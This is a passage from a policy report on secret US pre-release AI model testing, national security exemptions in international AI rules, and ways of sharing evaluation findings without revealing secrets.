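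In September more than two dozen organisations asked for the framework's release. Semafor reported that they told the White House it had a "fundamental responsibility" to disclose how the review worked. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include both the consumer group Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government.

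### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and its legal authority. It also asked for the same records about Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. The requests went to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The group sued on 1 September.

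The government first responded within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that it sent 132 pages, but they disclosed very little about the framework. In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* said the refusal came "despite" the agreement.

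The government's letter included an index that describes each document without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the entries:

| Records withheld | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a secrecy rule in another law; privilege |
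| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; a secrecy rule in another law; confidential business information |

"Privilege" here covers advice to the president, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice. The other law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats.

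The first message on the list about trusted partners dates from 25 June, more than five weeks before the government finished the framework. Officials were therefore choosing who could use at least one restricted model before they had finished writing the rules for doing so. The date also fits reports that OpenAI limited its models to vetted partners in late June. The only record the government identified on its legal authority is a draft of the executive order, dated nine days before the president signed it. Protect Democracy argues that no statute authorises the programme, and the draft would not answer that objection unless it cites one.

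The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what officials said in August. The exemption covers only properly classified information, but the White House official had spoken of the framework as unclassified material that the government preferred not to share. Officials had also gone over it with company staff, some of whom probably had no clearance. The index lists one version of the document. Parts of it may have been classified all along, perhaps because they refer to the threshold, and officials may have briefed companies only on the rest. Or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement.

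The government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" and that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is a strong claim about rules that are supposed to cover ordinary matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and the protection of trade secrets. By early November no court appeared to have ruled on it.

### The NSA as tester and user

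The NSA was not a defendant in the lawsuit, and it has said little about its part in the reviews. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but he did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One noted that officials had spent months discussing how large a role the agency should have.

The NSA also had its own uses for the models. Defense One cites a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency was doing this under special arrangements with Anthropic while the Pentagon and the company fought in court.

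These uses create the same conflict that the agency had over encryption standards. The NSA should treat great hacking skill as a danger when it tests a model, but as a user it would value that skill and might prefer that flaws the model found abroad went unrepaired. A tester with no operations of its own would not face this conflict. But people who break into networks for a living are well placed to judge whether a model's attacks would work, and the order also gives a part in the process to CISA, whose job is defence.

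By November, officials at the civilian centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader by then. It still belonged to the Commerce Department, but an informal arrangement like this can matter more than formal structure, because staff who answer to the White House are less likely to publish a finding that it dislikes. Nobody announced the change, so Congress had nothing to approve or reject.

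President Trump also chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei, a well-connected journalist, thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, but the White House has not given it as a reason.

In the same 6 December article that described the private talks over encryption, VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it is not entirely clear why the administration keeps it quiet, but he calls the government's approach smart and proactive.

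The article doesn't name the models, give dates or identify the power the officials used. "Pulled back" could partly refer to known events, since the June directive had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rejection would be new, and would conflict somewhat with a programme in which developers take part voluntarily and the government issues no licences. It would not necessarily break the order, because a company could agree to hold back a model if it shared the officials' worries, wanted government contracts or feared another export directive. Transformer had argued earlier in the year that American vetting had little influence on outcomes. If VandeHei's sources are right, this was no longer true by December, though the public still could not see which outcomes had changed.

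### Reasons and replies

The administration has not set out its case for secrecy in one place, but its best argument is for withholding the names of the trusted partners. A thief could use a list of the banks, utilities and companies that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking skills to decide where to look for it. The government also says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had supplied. These are good reasons to withhold the names, but they don't explain why the criteria for choosing partners should be secret. A company that is left out loses a head start in repairing its systems and perhaps in building products, and it can't argue that officials misapplied the criteria unless it knows what they are.

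A secret benchmark is also defensible, for the reasons given earlier about test questions and pass marks. However, it makes it harder for developers to find out early whether a model they are building will be covered. The framework partly solves this by letting them ask, but on 4 August only the invited companies knew about this procedure, so others could not use it.

Some supporters of the NSA's role point to its expertise. VandeHei, for example, writes that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. This seems overstated, given that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and tested Kimi K3 with the British within a week of its release. The claim is more convincing for codebreaking, where the NSA has far more expertise than any civilian body. AP's description of CAISI as "tiny" also supports the argument, although the administration helped to limit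 CAISI's capacity by removing its director and assigning its work elsewhere.

The decision to withhold the framework itself is the hardest to defend. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune (2026), which quoted McGuire, could not tell whether officials wanted to protect national security or to avoid comments from outside researchers. The total refusal in October makes it less likely that national security was the only reason, because an agency worried about the threshold could have blacked it out and released the rules on confidentiality. But the refusal came from the national cyber director's office in the White House, which wrote on behalf of all four defendants, so it is better evidence about the president's advisers than about the NSA.

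Critics also doubt that the administration will use its discretion fairly. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accepts that the government should test frontier models rigorously, but says this administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests weaken trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. The administration can reply that nobody has to take part, although that reply has been weaker since 12 June.

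Protect Democracy's filing lists others who needed the rules, including investors, independent testers studying the same weaknesses, and California legislators who were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. America's allies were no better informed. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain, whose institute had published the Kimi K3 results with CAISI less than two weeks earlier, did not respond.

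## How do national security exemptions shape international AI networks and reporting laws?

Allied governments could not read the White House's testing framework in 2026 because officials never published it. Most limits on international sharing are easier to see, since lawmakers and diplomats wrote them into public texts. A security objection can keep some incidents out of a shared system, remove detail from others, exclude some countries, or delay information until it is less useful. But not every such limit comes from a security objection, and the public record often doesn't show who wanted a particular limit.

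### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies to report serious incidents. A company that supplies a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks emergency calls, reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where the incident happened. A company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" reports to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious only if it leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so near misses don't count.

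Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies.

The word "exclusively" matters because armies and hospitals can buy the same software. According to *Recital 24* in the EU AI Act's preamble, a product with both military and civilian purposes has to meet the Act's requirements, although an army's own use of it is exempt. The recital justifies the exemption partly by the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and partly by the separate law that governs defence.

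National governments wanted a wide exemption. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes, and governments added national security through the Council of the EU, where their ministers meet. Slovenia, which held the Council's presidency in late 2021, proposed a compromise text. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected that it left unclear whether the military exemption covered systems that a company built on its own initiative to sell to armies, or military work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. According to a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the clause only in the final stages of their talks. These documents don't show whether intelligence services had asked their governments for the exemption.

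The post also suggests that the exemption may be narrower than it looks. The EU's highest court has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by citing national security, and a future ruling could apply that principle to the Act. National security is also hard to separate from public security, which includes ordinary policing.

Where the Act does apply, security interests mainly reduce how much detail is disclosed. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, classified information and national security interests. Before disclosing confidential information about some systems used by police, border and asylum authorities, an authority must consult both the authority that supplied the information and the body using the system if disclosure would endanger security. This resembles American originator control but is weaker, because the supplying authority can object but cannot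 block disclosure. Police also register many of their systems in a non-public part of the EU's database, and the Act creates no public register of incidents.

### One failure in three places

A hypothetical product ranks calls for help by urgency. After a software update, it treats messages that mix two languages as unimportant, and someone dies waiting. The same thing happens at a hospital that uses the product to sort emergency patients, a police force that uses it to dispatch officers, and an army unit that uses it to schedule medical evacuations.

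The Act lists emergency dispatch and patient triage among its high-risk uses. The table follows the Act as the EU passed it in 2024 and does not reflect the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk systems.

| Where the product fails | Whom the supplier must tell under the Act | Deadline after a death | What the user may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Market surveillance authority | 10 days | No special exception |
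| Police force | Market surveillance authority | 10 days | Sensitive operational data |
| Army unit | Nobody | None | Everything |

If the hospital's version counts as a medical device, the supplier instead reports the death to the medical devices authority under a separate law. If the police had used the product to judge the reliability of evidence, a data protection authority would normally supervise it. In cases the Act covers, the hospital or police force must also tell the supplier and then the authority, which must notify the Commission at once, so a fault that kills someone in Spain can become known in Poland.

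The army unit would presumably report the fault to its own command. A warning could still reach the hospital through the supplier. If the army tells the supplier, and the supplier finds the same fault in the civilian version, the Act requires the supplier to correct that version and, if it is dangerous, to inform the authorities. But the Act can't require the army to tell the supplier, and the supplier may be unable to pass on a classified report. The exemption can therefore harm civilians who use the same software.

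Two variations are harder to decide. The police force's counter-terrorism unit might claim that it used the product for national security, a claim the dispatch desk could not make. And if the product runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer might still have to report the death in the army unit to the AI Office, because Article 2 exempts AI "systems" and the Act treats general-purpose models as a separate category. A government could reply that the Act leaves its powers over national security untouched.

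### The Council of Europe, the UN and the OECD

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding AI convention for signature that September. Article 3 lets a country exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security exemption a blanket exemption and notes that it applies whatever type of body carries out the activity. The European Commission's proposal for the EU to join the convention (2025) stresses that security work must still comply with human rights law. Both descriptions are fair, but the human rights condition mostly repeats what countries already owe under other treaties.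 A country that doesn't apply the convention to its intelligence service also doesn't have to account for that service to the other members.

Civil society groups had asked for more. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a statement from the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs, started from the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets governments restrict some rights for national security but allows the European Court of Human Rights to decide whether a restriction was necessary. The court has no power over the United States or Israel, which signed the AI convention but are not members of the Council.

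The AI convention excludes national defence entirely. Nobody needed to lobby for this because, as the Commission points out, the Council's founding Statute already excludes defence from its work. The convention doesn't record who proposed the separate clause on national security.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act has a similar gap. This exclusion may matter more for incident reporting than the security exemptions do, because some of the most worrying behaviour appears while a company is still testing a model. Removing every security exemption would leave it in place, since it is meant to protect research.

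The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise existing research, and its mandate covers only the non-military domain. The Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, had the same limit. The UN discusses military AI separately, including in long-running talks on autonomous weapons, so the limit may reflect a division of labour rather than a concession to armed forces. Either way, the panel can assess how criminals might use a model to attack a power grid, but not how a military cyber command might.

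The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has no power to compel reports. It runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news, and in 2025 it published a common format for reporting them. The format has 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it. The OECD defines incidents as events that caused harm and hazards as events that could have, so its definitions cover near misses. A voluntary scheme needs no security exemption, because a defence ministry can ignore it. The monitor also misses whatever journalists don't find out, which probably includes most failures inside classified systems.

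### What the network of institutes has tested

Governments run joint tests through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has ten members and is coordinated by Britain. In its 2024 *Mission Statement*, the network planned joint testing and said members would share research results "as appropriate". It had completed three joint exercises by July 2025.

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B in October and November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the three public benchmarks they used. One consisted of primary-school maths problems and was probably too easy to separate strong models, yet Singapore's initial score was 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the Americans and 94.8% for the British. The institutes exchanged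 code and output logs and found that they had set different length limits and extracted the answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. In a reading test, where the institutes used different prompts, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

This exercise shows what an ally loses when a security agency removes detail from shared results, even though nothing in it was secret. Three friendly institutes needed one another's logs to explain a six-point gap on school maths. A government that receives only an overall score from a classified hacking test cannot tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or the test method.

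Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. Members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, more than in the first exercise. Human reviewers found errors in the automatic grading, particularly in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The exercise also included some hacking tasks, for which Britain ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on an internal one that France had developed. Members can therefore share unpublished test material with each other, at least for an open model.

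UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. One part had about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. The better agent behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. In the other part, the British, Australian and EU institutes tested two open models on public hacking benchmarks. Faults in the test machines affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

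The network named the models in its first two exercises, but in the third it called them Models A to F. A company using Model B could not tell from the results that its model was the weaker agent. *International Joint Testing Exercise*, the full report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), says that the exercise was meant to study methods rather than rank models. Nothing suggests that a security agency asked for the anonymity, and a wish to avoid a quarrel with developers would explain it equally well.

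The United States was the only member missing from the list of participants, but it had not left the network. It attended the network's July 2025 meeting, according to Australia's Department of Industry, and hosted another that December.

None of the three exercises reported on an unreleased model. On 19 November 2024, the day before the network's first meeting, the Americans and British on their own shared the results of parallel tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the tests covered biological, cyber and software abilities as well as safety. A smaller group can therefore share more detail, and a network that insists on giving every member the same information may receive less.

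Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should share some categories of information with the whole network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute, treats the network as a more trusted group than the network's published work would suggest, listing its members among those who could securely receive methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Whether members exchange such methods is not public.

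### A new name and some missing countries

When the network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, the UK government said the change reflected its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described it as part of a trend that the British and American institutes had already joined that year. The network's emphasis changed less than the new name suggests, because its joint exercises had concentrated on methods from the start.

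The American purpose in the network became more openly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for US interests.

That makes Chinese membership unlikely for now. China signed the declaration at the 2023 summit in Britain that led governments to set up these institutes, but has never been a member of the network. The American statement came 15 months after the network began, so it isn't evidence of why China was left out at the start. India has its own institute and is not a member either, although members held discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026. Rivalry with the United States is not the only reason a country might be absent.

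China's absence from the network limits information sharing more than testing. British and American evaluators could test a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 without China's help, but they have no comparable way to learn about accidents at Chinese companies or the results of Chinese government tests. China has little reason to share either with a network that one member uses to counter it.

### Which allies could use the restricted models

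Membership did not guarantee access to the most capable models. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government, and later released a less powerful version more widely. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview.

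According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, the government said it was concerned about weaknesses it had found in the safeguards against misuse. An American criminal could exploit those weaknesses as easily as a foreign one. The order singled out foreigners, including allies, probably because officials were using export law rather than because they had judged British or European testers unreliable.

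Britain asked for an exemption from the US ban on the AI model Mythos within days. Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, reported on 15 June that the prime minister's office was lobbying the White House. When the US government eased the ban later that month, it began with "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026), so allied governments had to wait behind private companies.

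ENISA did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that this was three months after selected partners received it. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, notes that Europeans could now test the model themselves instead of relying on Anthropic's assessments, but that it was no longer the company's newest. Even a three-month delay therefore left the EU testing a superseded model.

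American security officials may not have caused most of that delay. The export controls lasted only 18 days, and ENISA spent months negotiating with Anthropic. The government has withheld its messages to companies about trusted partners, which could show whether ENISA was waiting for American approval.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. The companies appeared to have decided to snub Britain.

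On 11 October the Telegraph gave a different explanation. It said the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release and had now withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This account fits the dates, but it doesn't identify the officials or their reasons, so the request can't be attributed to the NSA or any other security agency.

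The interruption was short, but it affected the tests that are hardest to replace. UK AISI can examine a model after its release, but by then criminals may be using any weakness it finds. The British also learned that their access depended on Washington's permission as well as the companies' goodwill. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. Losing access may have strengthened Britain's desire for such rules, but it could have wanted them anyway.

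Some cooperation continued. CAISI and UK AISI published their report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, between the export order and the first reports of trouble over Mythos 5.1. But testing Kimi K3 did not require either government to trust the other with an American company's unreleased model.

### The case for exemptions

Supporters of exemptions can argue that there would have been no agreement without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* criticises the convention's loopholes but calls such exclusions "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU all signed on the first day. Nobody can know whether they would have signed without the national security clause, but the American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 suggests that the United States might have refused.

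The argument is weaker for the AI Act. The EU didn't need to persuade a foreign power, and the Act already covers police forces, which also have informants and secret methods to protect. It lets them omit sensitive operational data. Its drafters could have tried something similar for the armed forces, such as a duty to tell the supplier about a dangerous fault without saying where it occurred. Member states would probably have objected that the EU had no power to impose even that, and the treaty gives them a reasonable case.

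Exempt agencies also have other ways to share information. Armed forces investigate their own accidents, and allied intelligence services exchange secrets through arrangements that long predate AI institutes. A general who learns that an AI system has failed can warn a counterpart in another country the same day. These channels work well for warning other armed forces and intelligence services, but poorly for warning a hospital that uses the same software.

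An exemption removes a duty to report but does not forbid reporting. Article 2 of the AI Act does not stop a defence ministry from sending a market surveillance authority a warning, with the military details removed, about a fault in a commercial product. But a cautious official may see little personal reason to send one.

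## Which rules and institutions let findings travel without the secrets behind them?

A defence ministry that wants to warn a hospital about a software fault has to separate the warning from the military secrets around it. Governments have dealt with this kind of problem for decades by rewriting reports, giving more readers security clearance, limiting what inspectors see, making data less precise, or handing the data to a neutral body.

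### Tear lines

A tear line is the point in a classified report below which the author writes for wider release. The text below it gives the substance but leaves out how the agency learned it. American agencies had guidelines for tear lines by 2004, when Congress also told the director of national intelligence to make reports available at the lowest possible classification. The current rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a directive the director's office (ODNI) issued in September 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), it requires authors to write tear lines "for the broadest possible readership" that protecting sources and methods allows.

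The agency that wrote the report decides what goes below the tear line. A related directive, ODNI's *ICD 710*, requires agencies that restrict a report to separate its sources and methods from its substance, but only "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse. The text below the tear line can also contain too little to be useful. Treasury Department staff complained that threat information from other agencies was typically classified and, once declassified, often lacked context, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025).

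### One finding for three readers

Here is an invented finding about an AI model, as an American test team might write it for cleared officials:

> In May, Model K, an unreleased model, found an unknown flaw in the Tarn remote-access gateway, which about 300 water utilities use. Model K wrote a working attack in 2 of 10 attempts with commercial tools, and in 7 of 10 with a search tool that the NSA built for its own operations. We set up the gateway like one the NSA had observed in a foreign ministry. Model K is above the threshold for a covered frontier model.

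The version for allied institutes is shorter:

> An unreleased American model found an unknown flaw in a remote-access gateway. It wrote a working attack in 2 of 10 attempts with commercial tools and did substantially better with tools we cannot describe. We attach the logs of the first ten attempts, without the attack code or the product's name. We will name the product when its maker releases a fix, which we expect by 30 June.

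The public version appears on the day of the repair:

> During government tests, an AI model found a serious flaw in the Tarn gateway. Version 4.2 fixes it. Some models can now turn such a flaw into a working attack, so operators should install fixes within days.

| Deleted detail | Deleted for | Reason | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign ministry | Allies and public | The ministry would learn that the NSA had seen its network | Perhaps never |
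| The NSA's tool and the score of 7 in 10 | Allies and public | Together they show how much the tool adds | When the NSA stops using the tool |
| The threshold result | Allies and public | Next to a score, it helps readers estimate the threshold | When the threshold changes |
| The model's name | Allies and public | The developer supplied the model in confidence | When the developer releases the model |
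| The attack code | Allies and public | Anyone could use it | When operators have repaired nearly every gateway |
| The 300 water utilities | Allies and public | Attackers would know whom to try first | When those utilities have installed the repair |
| The product's name | Allies | A leak would expose users who cannot yet protect themselves | When the maker releases the repair |
| The score of 2 in 10 | Public | Rivals could track American progress | When similar models are public |

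Only the first three deletions depend mainly on a security agency's judgement. The developer can decide about the model's name, and the gateway's maker knows when the repair will be ready.

Two deletions are debatable. The allies' water utilities may use the gateway, so the Americans should probably give the product's name in confidence to the allies' cyber agencies, even if they withhold it from the AI institutes. A rival would learn little from the score of 2 in 10, and the public cannot judge how reliable the attack is without it.

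The allied version also needs its vague sentence about better tools. Without it, an ally would conclude that the model usually fails.

### Classified annexes and cleared readers

Congress often requires an agency to submit an unclassified report and lets it put classified details in an annex. The public gets a text it can quote, and cleared members of Congress can compare the two to check that the public one is fair.

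That check can come too late. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies finished a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published an unclassified paper on the same subject days later. Congress voted to authorise war that month. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the public paper had left out caveats that were in the classified estimate, making the agencies seem more certain than they were.

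Even unclassified reports can come with unnecessary restrictions. The inspectors' unclassified joint report has a notice on its cover forbidding recipients to pass it on without permission, although the Justice Department's inspector general has put the report online.

A government can also keep the secrets in its findings and clear more people to read them. The Department of Homeland Security had 1,991 active clearances for people in private companies in 2024, 396 of them new, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The Commerce Department authorised no clearances for sharing cyber threat information with companies, though that count excludes the staff of its own AI centre.

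A clearance helps only if the person who holds it can act alone. A cleared engineer who learns of a fault is not allowed to explain it to the uncleared colleagues who have to repair it. Keeping classified data on separate systems causes a similar problem. The Commerce and Justice departments had no way to move threat data from classified systems to unclassified ones, so they could not use it to protect their ordinary networks. In 2023 CISA, the civilian cyber agency, ran a service that gave a small number of infrastructure companies 2,315 classified warning signs and countermeasures. It shut the service down that December because the cost in technology and staff outweighed any likely benefit.

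The Treasury makes better use of cleared staff. Its analysts read intelligence about threats to banks and write unclassified versions, which the department's intelligence office checks before the analysts send them to financial companies. CAISSI could do the same for AI developers or hospitals, but the agency that classified the original would still have to agree.

### Managed access

A government that doubts another's honesty and wants to look for itself needs more than a rewritten report. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections under managed access, which lets the host cover or withhold items if it can show compliance in another way.

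A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" at any site. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters vote of its members. The host has no right to refuse, but it can put away papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, and it can ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means. For example, a host that will not open a room containing a secret radar might let inspectors take a wipe sample from the floor just inside the door.

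The host may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter. That is enough time to hide documents, but chemicals leave traces that are hard to remove. An AI company could delete logs or swap one model for another in minutes, so inspectors would need much faster access or records made in advance.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules for these inspections have never been tested on a host with something to hide. Inspectors have, however, visited declared chemical plants thousands of times under milder arrangements.

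For an AI model, the host could conceal the weights, the training data and customers' files while inspectors ran an agreed set of tests and recorded only whether the model passed each one. This would answer a narrow question without revealing much else. But the more the host conceals, the harder it is for inspectors to know that they are testing the right model.

### Blurring and delay

The American armed forces developed the Global Positioning System (GPS), which lets a receiver work out its position from satellite signals. The Defense Department kept an accurate encrypted signal for itself and its allies. In the 1990s it made the civilian signal worse, mainly by adding small errors to the satellites' clocks. A civilian receiver was accurate to within about 100 metres 95% of the time, which is good enough for a ship in open sea but not for a driver looking for a turning.

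Civilians soon found a way round this, because the errors were nearly the same for every receiver in an area. To simplify, suppose a receiver at a precisely surveyed lighthouse gives a position 60 metres too far east. It can radio that error to nearby ships, which shift their own readings 60 metres west. The US Coast Guard ran a service of this kind, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part had introduced.

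The degradation also hurt the armed forces. They had too few military receivers during the 1991 Gulf War, so many soldiers used civilian ones, and the Defense Department temporarily switched the errors off. President Clinton ended them for good in May 2000, after the military showed that it could block the signal in a chosen region instead. Civilian receivers immediately became up to ten times more accurate.

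If an agency lowered every published AI score by the same secret amount, anyone who learned one true score could work out all the others. Broad bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" are harder to reverse, but they give defenders less information, and a secret boundary between bands can leak in the same way as a secret pass mark.

Delaying publication does not distort a finding, but someone has to decide when the delay ends. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes, whether or not a repair is ready, so the maker cannot delay publication indefinitely by doing nothing. A security agency that controls both the finding and the publication date faces no such pressure.

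### A neutral body in the middle

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and still operates, and the FAA pays for most of it.

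A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying facts, return the identity slip to the reporter and put the anonymous account in a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

The FAA supplements confidentiality with a promise not to use the reports to punish people. It normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The promise does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to other authorities. NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

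The system is good at finding hazards but bad at counting them, because nobody knows how many people don't report. NASA also cannot ask the reporter more questions once it has returned the identity slip.

The same design would suit reports of AI incidents, which companies are reluctant to make because reporting incriminates them. The system would need a collector without enforcement powers or spying operations, and a waiver for companies that report promptly. CAISI formally meets the first condition, but its close work with the NSA and its informal reporting to the White House would make some companies hesitate to report.

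Anonymity would also be weaker than it is for pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so the details of an incident may identify the company involved. Reports from hospitals and other users would be easier to anonymize.

### Cyber threat sharing since 2015

The closest working system to shared AI reporting is the one American companies and agencies use to warn each other about cyberattacks. It rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the government cited when it withheld its messages about trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies sharing threat information under the act are protected from liability, including under antitrust law. The information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. In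 return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

In 2016 CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service that passes warnings from machine to machine. The warnings are mostly "indicators", technical signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious website. CISA removes the supplier's name from each indicator and immediately sends the indicator to the other participants. Some unclassified indicators come from classified operations. Each of these works like a very short tear line, because a firewall can block an address without its operator knowing how an agency found it.

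The service has had an unstable history, as the DHS inspector general's figures show:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and countermeasures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation halved in 2021, when all the legal protections were in force, so protection from lawsuits was not enough to keep participants. The Record reported that the inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and retain them.

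Volume collapsed a year later for a different reason. One federal agency, which the inspectors did not name, had supplied about nine million indicators. It stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to the common one (The Washington Times, 2024). Its objection may have been sound, but its withdrawal removed most of what the service carried, and participants had no public explanation to assess.

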